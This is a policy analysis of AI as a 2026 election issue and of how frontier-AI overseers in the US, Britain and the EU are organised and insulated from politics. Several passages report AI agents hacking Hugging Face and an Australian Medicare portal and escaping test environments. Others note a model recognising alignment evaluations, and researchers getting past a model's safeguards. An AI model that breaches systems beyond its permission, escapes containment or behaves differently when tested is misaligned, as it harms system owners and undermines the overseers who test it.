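Before the US midterm elections on 3 November 2026, Claims Journal called AI a key issue and reported that many candidates from both parties were running against its expansion. In Pennsylvania, the Democrat Paige Cognetti challenged the Republican Rob Bresnahan in one of the state's most competitive districts. Garekar (2026), in *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states*, quotes a Cognetti advertisement that linked data centres to the state's experience with earlier industries and described big companies that had "taken what they wanted and left us with their mess to clean up".

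Other evidence suggests the issue mattered less than the advertising implied. NewsRadio 600 WMT's *Survey* (2026) reported in late October that data centres were not a major priority for registered voters in five battleground states, including Iowa. Both reports could be right, because voters can be angry about a data centre and still worry more about their rent.

An issue like this can still matter in a close district. Suppose 4% of voters there would have split evenly between two candidates, but a planned data centre leads three-quarters of them to support the same one. That candidate now gets 3% of the total vote from this group instead of 2%, and the opponent gets 1% instead of 2%. The margin moves by 2 points, which could decide a close race even though the other 96% of voters chose for other reasons. National polls can miss such effects, much as a national poll about military spending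 would have been a poor guide to opinion in a town that was losing its base.

Trump influenced the vote more than AI did. In Pew Research Center's July survey, 42% of registered voters thought of their vote as one against him and 22% as one for him. Besley and Coate's argument about bundled issues implies that a voter who cared more about the president than about AI could not vote on AI separately.

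Neither party had gained much from the issue by October. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, a difference well within the margin of error. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) found a Democratic lead of 26% to 19%, but Democrats also led on eleven of the twelve other issues in that poll. In the ABC poll, 49% trusted neither party on AI, the highest share for any of the thirteen issues. AP-NORC's figure was lower, at 39%, mainly because more people chose "both equally". In each poll, about 55% trusted neither party or both equally.

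Most of the disapproval of Trump's handling of AI probably also reflects what people already thought of him, rather than their views on AI. Labow reports that 31% of adults approved of how he was handling it, and in a later AP-NORC survey 36% approved of his overall performance.

Partisans do differ in how worried they are, as the table shows.

| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too quickly (AP-NORC, September) | 76% | 54% |
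| AI is bad for society (ABC/Post/Ipsos, October) | 63% | 47% |
| High risk that AI increases economic inequality (same poll) | 66% | 36% |
| High risk of human extinction from AI (same poll) | 40% | 24% |

These gaps are moderate, and the parties agree on some subjects. Majorities of both saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs and a high risk that it would hack secure computer systems. An AI regulator would start in a better position than the Medicare board did, but a party that saw an advantage in attacking or defending it might well widen the gaps.

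### Which AI subjects hold attention

Voters encounter AI through several issues, and data centres currently provoke the clearest opposition. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72% of adults opposed one in their community, up from 65% in March. Opposition probably grew, because a change of more than about 5 points is unlikely to be chance if the two samples had similar margins of error. In May, Gallup found that seven in ten opposed a local data centre, including 48% who were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*).

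A data centre keeps people's attention because it stays in one place and uses power every day. EconoTimes quotes the business professor Tamilla Triantoro as saying that "AI faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". Claims Journal links the backlash against data centres to a surge in electricity prices, which households see in every bill. Some voters who tell pollsters that the cost of living matters most may therefore have data centres partly in mind. Concern about AI's effects on the environment has also grown over the past year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

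Much of this opposition seems to be about electricity bills and the local environment rather than what AI systems can do. Chalfant (2026), in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, reports that support for statewide bans on new data centres weakens if AI companies commit to paying the centres' electricity costs and reducing local environmental harm. A national body that tested AI models would not normally decide where companies build data centres, so its decisions could attract much less attention than the 30% in Gallup's poll suggests, unless politicians persuade voters that it is responsible for the data centres too.

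In the ABC News poll, 65% of adults saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, with majorities in every age and income group. But *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that only 27% of workers worried in September that technology could make their own job obsolete. The questions differ, but together the results suggest that many people expect AI to take other people's jobs rather than their own. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, was an exception. He told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks running on his motorway day and night.

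The share of workers worried about their own jobs had risen by 7 points in a year, which looks more like a gradual trend than a reaction to one event. Large layoffs could speed it up. They would also lead voters to blame AI for problems in the economy, which most voters already rank as their top issue, so AI could matter to them without ranking high on its own.

Children come up more often in voters' comments than in the poll percentages. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah who uses AI to create assignments, told Ortutay and Sanders that the country had to protect children, teenagers and privacy. Parents can see their children use chatbots every day, so the subject might hold attention as steadily as electricity bills do. These polls do not test that.

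Model releases are at the other extreme. None of the polls above covers a particular release, and few voters could say how one model differs from the previous one. In June, 68% supported a formal review of advanced models, but they probably would not follow the reviews, just as most British newspaper readers do not follow NICE's routine evaluations. Voters are more likely to pay attention to a release later, if the model does something harmful.

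Security incidents also draw sudden attention, even though the underlying fear is constant. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Claims Journal says that this and other breaches increased pressure on Trump's hands-off approach, and that the fears they fuelled led Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to promise to slow the development of the most advanced models. In an ABC News poll in October, 73% of adults saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, a larger share than for any other danger reported from the poll.

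The share of people expecting more harm than good from AI hardly changed between March and September, while opposition to local data centres grew. This is weak evidence that a continuing local problem changes more minds than a distant breach, because neither question measures attention and many people may have expected breaches all along.

A case in Australia shows that attention can come months after an incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", and that the government was by then planning tighter control of AI.

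For about three months, the breach caused no political pressure because neither voters nor ministers knew about it. Disclosure created the controversy, much as it did with the partial meltdown at Fermi 1. The reaction was strong even though the breach did little direct harm. A regulator that learned of such a breach before the public would have to decide how soon to reveal it. Waiting would keep the breach quiet for a while, but the Atomic Energy Commission's experience suggests that people would later also hold the delay against the regulator.

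## The bodies that oversee frontier AI today

No insulated agency yet regulates frontier AI in the United States, Britain or the European Union. The three public bodies that do most of the official work on it are part of larger executive institutions, which choose their leaders and set their budgets. Only the European one belongs to an institution that can legally take a model off the market. Since September 2026, the American government has also relied on auditors whom the AI companies hire.

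| Overseer | Who controls its leaders | Who pays | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| US centre for AI standards, in the Commerce Department | The commerce secretary, and through him the president | Congress, about $10 million a year | None |
| UK AI Security Institute, in the science and technology department | Ministers and senior civil servants | The department, about eight times the American sum | None |
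| European AI Office, in the European Commission | The Commission | The EU budget | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Outside auditors under the White House Accord | The company that hires them | The same company | None |

### Two institutes with new names

Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. Both institutes tested new models with the developers' permission. Neither had a founding statute, so a minister could change the name or remit by announcement, as both governments did in 2025.

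Britain was the first to rename its AI safety institute. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. At the same time, it announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services.

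The British government's priorities explain this change better than public attention does. No accident or popular campaign preceded it. The government was looking to AI for economic growth, and Kyle spoke days after a summit in Paris where the American vice-president, JD Vance, had criticised heavy regulation and the preoccupation with safety.

The British institute still seems to work on safety despite its change of name. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) includes a test of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, which in 96% of cases considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The institute therefore still gets some models before release and studies whether they behave differently when tested, which is a safety question.

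On 3 June 2025, less than five months after Donald Trump took office, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre would still test models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, under voluntary agreements with developers. It would also assess foreign systems for hidden weaknesses and represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

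Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the same core mission under a new name and took its survival as a sign of support from both parties. The list of tasks supports parts of both readings, since the centre still does testing but now also advocates for the industry it tests.

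Lewis found that American agencies are more likely to be closed once a president of the other party takes office. This agency stayed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency within the Commerce Department, so it did not close by his definition. Few voters probably knew of it under either name.

### The American centre in 2026

In May 2026 the centre signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and by then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that staff could see what the models could do without them.

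CAISI has not had a settled leader. In April the administration hired Collin Burns as director, but he left in less than a week, according to 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va* (2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and gave no reason. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been acting head since then, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026).

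An executive order of 2 June 2026 partly bypassed the centre, which kept its tasks while the most sensitive judgements went to other agencies. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities. They were also to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", according to *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a summary by the law firm McDermott. The centre leads only unclassified evaluations.

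The order also invites companies to show the government their most capable models before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to require licences or permits. Another firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), calls the arrangement voluntary "in form", because it includes secret benchmarks and a review window that the government manages.

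The administration completed the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) described the result as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* and asked which models it covers, who has seen it, and whether companies that follow it may still share models with other governments. If he is right, the arrangement may stop a release in practice even though it legally cannot, because a company that wants government contracts may hesitate to ignore an objection. Outsiders would have trouble finding out whether this had happened, just as they had trouble learning what the Atomic Energy Commission knew about Fermi 1.

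In November the centre's position weakened further. Former officials said the White House had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The centre had also stopped publishing its safety findings on certain systems, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. Critics feared that officials might soften findings to suit the industry. Others thought that moving closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since an office close to the president may get a larger budget but lose the freedom to publish findings that embarrass him.

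The dates help to separate the effects of public attention from those of government priorities. The administration dismissed Burns and signed the June order before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, so anger over that breach cannot have caused either. The move towards the White House came later, while worry about AI was growing, so public attention may have contributed to it. The White House has not explained the move. It did not answer specific questions about the centre and pointed instead to Trump's new AI task force.

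The centre's second change of name certainly came from the president. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks as the 2025 announcement, with "SI" in place of "AI". Officials appear to take the new term seriously. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, describes the homeland security secretary correcting a reporter's use of "AI" on a day when every flight in the country was grounded.

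Congress could make the centre harder to close. In June a House committee advanced a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Agencies created by statute tended to last longer in Lewis's data. But the bill would protect the centre's existence more than its independence, and it would not stop a president from dismissing another director within days.

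### The European AI Office

The European AI Office is a unit of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which appoints its director and pays its staff. The office has no protection from the Commission, but the Commission itself is unusually insulated from voters. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, and the European Parliament can dismiss them only as a group, by a two-thirds majority of the votes cast.

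The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, placed duties on providers of general-purpose models from August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. A case can go through these stages:

1. The Commission asks the provider for documents and information.
2. If the answers are inadequate, or if it suspects a risk to the whole EU market, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may demand access to the model, including its source code.
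3. It can require the provider to comply with the act or reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's availability, or order the provider to withdraw or recall it.
4. It can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. Providers can challenge fines before the EU's Court of Justice. A company doesn't need a licence or other approval before it releases a model, so the Commission has to act afterwards.

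The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had reportedly been asking the companies since at least October how they contain and test their models. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026) cites some lawyers who argue that the act's research exemption covers such testing.

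The objection has some merit, because the act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into another company's computers is arguably operating in those conditions, whatever its developer intended. The Commission might also look at whether the companies failed in their duties for models already on sale. A court may have to decide how far these arguments apply.

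Legislators set the date for the new powers in 2024, before the summer's incidents, but the incidents do seem to have determined whom the Commission would investigate first. A large fine would be visible and costly to a well-known company, and the United States might respond with trade pressure, as it did over Britain's threshold for new drugs. The American centre's official tasks already include resisting foreign regulation.

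### The White House Accord

The United States has answered the same incidents with promises. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control. Each company should have

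- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again;
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

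Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no legal requirement, but it leaves open the possibility that laws will eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

A presidential task force follows up on the promises. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Trump had put Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the force, whose members include the vice-president and the Treasury secretary. In early December the force and the six companies agreed on dates. (SpaceX, which owns xAI, now signs for it.) By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.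 Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

This puts much of the daily oversight in private hands, with the president as sponsor. The oversight is well insulated in one respect, because a president cannot dismiss a private auditor. But the auditor depends on the company it audits, which chooses it, pays it and can presumably replace it next year. Accounting has the same problem, and after Enron collapsed Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The accord has no equivalent. Microsoft has a testing agreement with the American centre but is not among the six signatories, and any signatory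 can withdraw without breaking the law.

The promises may still have some effect. A company that lied about its audits could face lawsuits from customers or investors, and a board that has received a written warning will find it harder to plead ignorance after an accident. The accord also followed a run of public disclosures, so attention to AI did produce a response here, but it required little of the president and nothing of Congress, and it left every decision about release with the companies.

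### Proposals for a more insulated authority

Several proposals call for stronger oversight. The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), by Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would create an independent body to license companies that build advanced general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and strict conflict-of-interest rules would keep its staff from becoming too close to the industry.

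Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023) make the fullest case for a scheme of this sort in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argue that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that a developer may be unable to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and that copies can spread quickly. A regulator that waits for harm may therefore act too late. They doubt that self-regulation is enough and discuss licences for deploying, and perhaps for developing, the most capable models. They also acknowledge that licensing could slow innovation and that the industry could capture the regulator, as happened to the commission that regulated American railways.

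The economist Anton Korinek had earlier proposed a body closer to a central bank. In *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced AI*, published by Brookings in 2021, he called for an AI Control Council that would be independent of outside influence, including that of technology companies, and able to attract leading technical experts. He named the Federal Reserve as the closest model because it has independence, ample money, regulatory power and a strong research staff. His reasons concern expertise as much as politics. An agency that cannot understand the newest systems must take the companies' word for what those systems do, and the American centre's $10 million would not hire many of the experts those companies also want.

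The fear of market turmoil that helps protect the Fed would not protect an AI council. Investors in AI companies might well welcome an attack on a regulator that had delayed a profitable model.

A third design gives the daily work of regulation to private firms but keeps them answerable to the state. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes how this would work. Government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum acceptable rate of some kind of harm. It would license private regulators that could show they achieve those results, and require every AI developer to buy the services of one. Developers could choose among them, so the regulators would have reason to find cheaper and better methods. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the knowledge and speed to write detailed rules for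 AI, and that companies regulating themselves lack democratic legitimacy.

Developers may pick the most lenient regulator, so Hadfield and Clark want government to check the regulators' results and to suspend or revoke the licences of those that fail. This is the main difference from the accord, under which nobody licenses the auditors and each company can largely decide for itself what counts as passing. Clark has an interest in the scheme because his company, Anthropic, would be one of the regulators' customers, but the scheme would also subject Anthropic to a regulator it could not ignore.

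### What American law still allows

After *Slaughter*, a new federal agency that grants licences or punishes companies would exercise executive power, so its leaders probably cannot have for-cause protection. The footnote in *Cook* also discourages Congress from placing such an agency inside the Fed. Blumenthal and Hawley's oversight body and Korinek's council would be legal, but the president could replace their members whenever he disliked a decision.

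Congress could still give an AI agency its own source of funding. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its budget from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote, and the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement 7–2 in 2024. An AI agency could draw on a similar source or charge fees to developers. Such funding protects an agency from a hostile Congress, but the agency's own leader can still refuse the money. The president has been able to dismiss the bureau's director at will since 2020, and in February 2025 Trump's acting director, Russell Vought, told the Fed that the bureau would not take its next payment.

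A rule that forbids release by default is harder to evade. Suppose the law lets a company release a model unless an agency objects within 30 days. A president can then let companies release every model by leaving the agency's seats empty, as Obama left those of the Medicare board. If the law instead forbids release without a licence, empty seats stop every release, and the companies will press the president to fill them. This helps keep the agency in existence, but it does less to protect its judgement, because the president could still appoint people who approve everything.

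Congress could limit such appointees by writing the tests into the statute. If a licence required a published evaluation against stated criteria, a court could set aside an approval that ignored them. But somebody would need standing to sue, which usually requires showing a concrete injury, and fear of what a model might do may not qualify. Detailed criteria also become outdated quickly because AI capabilities change from month to month.

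A body that only tests and publishes is easier to defend legally, because it exercises little or no executive power. Congress could place it in the legislative branch, like its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a 15-year term and whom the president cannot dismiss. But the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress may not give executive power to an official whom Congress can remove, so such a body could warn about a model but not block it. Congress could also defund it, as it did the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

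A president could not fire the staff of licensed private regulators, but he could fire the official who licenses them, and that official could threaten to revoke the licence of a firm that was too strict. Congress also could not leave the final decision to the private firms. In 2025 the Supreme Court approved a private company's role in running a federal telephone subsidy partly because a government commission kept control of the decisions. Spreading verification among many private firms would make quiet interference take more work, but an official whom the president could fire would still have the final say.

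States have the most freedom to insulate a regulator. *Slaughter* concerns the president's powers under the federal Constitution, so a state can still give its regulator fixed terms and for-cause protection if its own constitution permits. A large state such as California could influence releases nationwide, because few developers would want to give up its customers or build a separate model for them. But Congress could override the state's law, and companies angered by a strict regulator would have strong reason to ask for that.

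## Which AI decisions could stay technical: deployment, jobs and national security

American law now gives a new federal regulator little protection from the president, so an AI body's independence would depend largely on whether politicians wanted to attack it. The table compares eight episodes involving six bodies.

| Body | Decision | How it became visible | Who lost | Who defended it | Outcome |
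|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base closure commissions | Which bases to close | Published lists and hearings | Towns near listed bases | Members of Congress from other districts | All five lists took effect, but Congress stopped ordering rounds |
| Medicare board | Cuts to payments | "Death panel" accusation | Nobody yet; doctors and drug suppliers feared cuts | Democrats, some of them lukewarm | Terminated before it had members |
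| NICE, cancer drugs | Which drugs the NHS buys | Patients named in newspapers | Patients refused a drug | Health economists | Bypassed for under six years |
| NICE, price threshold | How much to pay for extra health | A trade deal | Drug companies | Experts and campaigners | Ministers took over the threshold |
| Atomic Energy Commission | Reactor licences and safety | Hearings, lawsuits and disputes among scientists | Utilities and people near reactors | One committee of Congress | Terminated and split up |
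| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1979 | Reactor safety | An accident | Utilities | Voters who wanted stricter rules | Kept its powers under a new chairman |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2025 | Reactor licences and safety | A president's order | Reactor developers | Democrats in Congress | One member dismissed, rules under White House review |
| Federal Reserve | Interest rates | Constant news coverage | Borrowers | Economists, former officials and investors | Kept its legal protection, with one dismissal in dispute |

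What the public wanted from an agency affected its independence more than how visible the agency was. Public demand for stricter nuclear safety strengthened the nuclear regulator, but when voters wanted a drug that NICE had refused, ministers had a reason to go around NICE. The Fed and the nuclear regulator of 1979 kept most of their independence despite being very prominent, whereas NICE lost control of its threshold, and the nuclear regulator later lost a commissioner, without much public anger behind either change.

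Politicians also tended to start with whatever needed the fewest votes, such as a special fund, empty seats or a letter of dismissal. Defenders helped most when they stood to lose something from a successful attack. Members of Congress whose military bases were safe did not want a new closure list, and investors did not want higher inflation. The experts who objected to the change at NICE had less to bargain with.

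The fates of the two boards for painful decisions are hard to explain with a simple rule, because one hurt identifiable towns and still had its decisions carried out, while the other disappeared without having hurt anyone.

### Three tests for delegating a decision

Economists and a central banker have proposed tests for which decisions an insulated body should make. In *Is Government Too Political?* (1997), written soon after he left his post as vice chairman of the Fed, Alan Blinder pointed out that the usual arguments for an independent central bank apply to many other government decisions. Tax policy, for example, is also technical, and its downsides also come years before its benefits, but Congress still decides it.

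Blinder would ask how much a decision depends on expertise and how much on values, whether it needs a long view, and whether it affects most people alike or singles out particular groups. He found no clear answer to the last question, because lobbying does the most damage when a policy singles out groups, which favours using experts, but choosing who wins and loses is a value judgement that politicians should make. He tentatively proposed that Congress set the goals of the tax system, appointed professionals design the details, and Congress then vote on the whole package, as it did with base closures. He thought Congress might be eager to give up power over "the apportionment of pain", but the fate of the Medicare board suggests that he was too optimistic.

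Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini, in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), built a model around a difference in motive. An official wants to look talented to other professionals, while a politician wants to do well enough to win re-election. The public sees only a result, which is

result = ability + effort + luck.

Neither policymaker knows their own ability when choosing how hard to work. Let *A* be the variance of ability (how widely possible policymakers differ) and *L* the variance of luck. If an effort of *a* costs *a*²/2 and both policymakers value their rewards equally, they choose

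official's effort = *A* / (*A* + *L*)

politician's effort = 1 / √(2π(*A* + *L*)).

If *L* = 1 and ability hardly varies (*A* = 0.25), as on an easy task, the official's effort is 0.20 and the politician's is 0.36. On a hard task, where ability varies a lot (*A* = 9), the official's effort rises to 0.90 and the politician's falls to 0.13. A good result is then strong evidence of talent, so the official works harder to get one. The politician's re-election depends more on ability, so extra effort changes the odds less. The model therefore favours officials for hard technical tasks.

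Dividing money is different because an incumbent can use it to win votes. Suppose an incumbent has 90 to share among three voters and needs two of their votes. Each voter expects about 30 from a challenger, because nobody knows whom the challenger would favour. The incumbent can let the total shrink to 60, give two voters 30 each and still keep their support. Alesina and Tabellini conclude that politicians always prefer to keep control of redistribution, even where voters would do better with a fair official. They cite research from India, where an independent commission followed stated goals of fairness more closely than a commission of politicians did when sharing out revenue among the states.

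A companion paper, *Bureaucrats or politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2008), adds that officials are the better choice where politicians are short-sighted or vested interests have large stakes, while politicians are better where the public's preferences are uncertain or compensating losers matters. All four conditions apply to frontier AI, so these criteria support both choices.

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, is stricter than Blinder. In *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, published in The Regulatory Review, he argues that expertise cannot justify insulation, because experts could publish advice and leave the decision to politicians. He finds a better justification when the public broadly supports a goal that politicians will be tempted to abandon before an election. But this problem arises throughout government, so Tucker adds limits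 that Blinder did not.

Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints the full list of conditions from Tucker's 2018 book. Among other things, the legislature must be able to specify the goal and oversee the agency, public preferences must be reasonably stable, and the agency's tools must be likely to work. The agency must not make "big choices on distributional trade-offs or society's values", or choices that materially shift political power. Tucker (2023), in slides also called *Unelected Power*, gives tax and social security as examples of big choices. He contrasts financial stability, which nearly everyone wants, with environmental policy, which divides the public.

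Critics doubt that anyone can draw the line so neatly. *Independent Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy* argues that monetary policy now has such large distributive effects that a strict version of the rule would end central banks' independence. Binder (2015) likewise found the contrast between monetary and tax policy much less obvious than it had been. The rule is still usable if "big" excludes side effects an agency cannot avoid, but then people will argue over what counts as big.

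### Deployment

Deciding whether a company may release a model involves choosing how to test it, how much risk to accept, and what to do if it fails.

Test methods are the best candidates for delegation. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the American government restricted the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past the model's safeguards. They had prompted it to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reported that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that finding, but specialists with access to the models could check it.

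Anthropic also observed that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a "jailbreak", a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. It proposed scoring each one by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attack then takes, and how easily others could find the technique. A public board could maintain such a scale for years without most voters noticing. Tucker's requirement that an agency's tools should work is harder to meet, because models increasingly pick up signs that they are being tested, and passing a test may therefore be weak evidence of how they will behave in use.

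Risk thresholds depend more on values. Suppose that a million requests to a model include 100 harmful ones. A strict filter blocks 99 of the harmful requests and 20,000 harmless ones, while a looser filter blocks 90 and 2,000. The strict filter stops nine more harmful requests but blocks 18,000 more harmless ones, or 2,000 for each additional harmful request stopped. These figures are invented, and testers can measure the equivalents for a real model, but their expertise is not enough to decide whether stopping one more harmful request justifies blocking 2,000 harmless ones. Anthropic faced this choice with Fable 5, whose improved filter also blocked more ordinary coding work.

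Elected politicians could make that choice and leave the testing to a board. Similarly, British ministers set the inflation target, and the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. But statisticians publish the inflation rate every month, whereas nobody can observe the probability of a rare catastrophe. If the law allowed a 0.1% chance of one each year and a careless board let the chance rise to 1%, the probability of ten years without a catastrophe would fall only from 99% to 90%. Legislators could not tell from the record whether the board had obeyed. They would do better to limit something measurable, such as how often a model completes a specified attack in tests.

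Refusing a model creates identifiable losers. If the model is minor, a refusal might attract as little attention as most of NICE's do. If millions of people want it or the military depends on it, the refusal is a big choice in Tucker's sense, however good the tests are. Even the board's remit would be contentious, because the definition of a frontier model would determine which companies faced a delay. That definition was still unclear in July, according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026).

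### Jobs

An AI safety board would probably decide very little about employment. The main choices about lost jobs concern taxes, unemployment benefits, training and labour law. Tucker would leave the major choices to legislators, and so would Alesina and Tabellini, because those choices involve compensating the people who lose out.

Voters might blame the board anyway. If it licensed a model in March and an insurer used the model to replace 5,000 clerks in June, a politician could say that the board had approved the layoffs. A statute could forbid the board to consider employment. That would help the board in court, but opponents called the Medicare board a rationing body even though its statute banned rationing.

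An AI board would also have trouble responding to mass layoffs. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear regulator could give frightened voters the stricter rules they wanted. The AI board could tighten its safety tests, but a model that passed them could still do a clerk's work.

*Unelected Power* (2018), a review of Tucker's book in The American Interest, warns against giving an agency conflicting goals with large distributive effects. Doing so only moves the conflict, and it damages the legitimacy of agencies that have better reasons for independence. Congress would be making this kind of delegation if it told the board to weigh jobs against innovation. Slowing a model's deployment to save jobs would help some workers and hurt customers who might have paid less. Safety testers have no special knowledge of how to weigh those interests, and a board that tried would make its safety findings look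 political too.

### National security

Secrecy does not guarantee low salience. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was unpublished, so secrecy can attract attention that a dull public document would not.

Presidents also have their own reasons to intervene, whether or not voters are paying attention. The government restricted Fable 5 in response to a technical report, not a public outcry. The order barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that later in June, the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (NBC Palm Springs, 2026) reports that officials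 approved access customer by customer.

These episodes involved no insulated board, so they show a president's motives and tools rather than an agency's defeat. But the same tools would work against a board. The Commerce Department could use export controls to restrict a model the day after a board licensed it, and for-cause protection would not prevent that bypass.

A government can even weaken another country's testers. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from Britain's AI institute so that it could secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). A testing body loses much of its purpose without models to test, and in this case neither British voters nor ministers made the decision.

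Security can be a reason to release a model quickly as well as a reason to delay it. Tech Brew's *Anthropic's top models are back* points out that Fable 5 returned just as a Chinese model matched a top American one on key cybersecurity benchmarks. The government is also a customer. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to allow its models to be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. A board that withheld a model the military wanted would be challenging the president on a subject that affects his own powers and reputation.

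Specialists could still run classified tests and report to selected legislators. That would keep some expertise outside the White House, but the legislators might end up protecting the testers, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy protected the agency it oversaw. A decision to withhold a model from an ally or give it to the armed forces shifts power between governments, so it fails Tucker's test more clearly than anything else a board might do.

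### A six-month delay

Suppose Congress has created a five-member AI safety board and banned the release of frontier models without a licence from the board. A leading company has promised a new model for January. The board finds that the model too often helps unskilled users attack power grids and delays the release until July.

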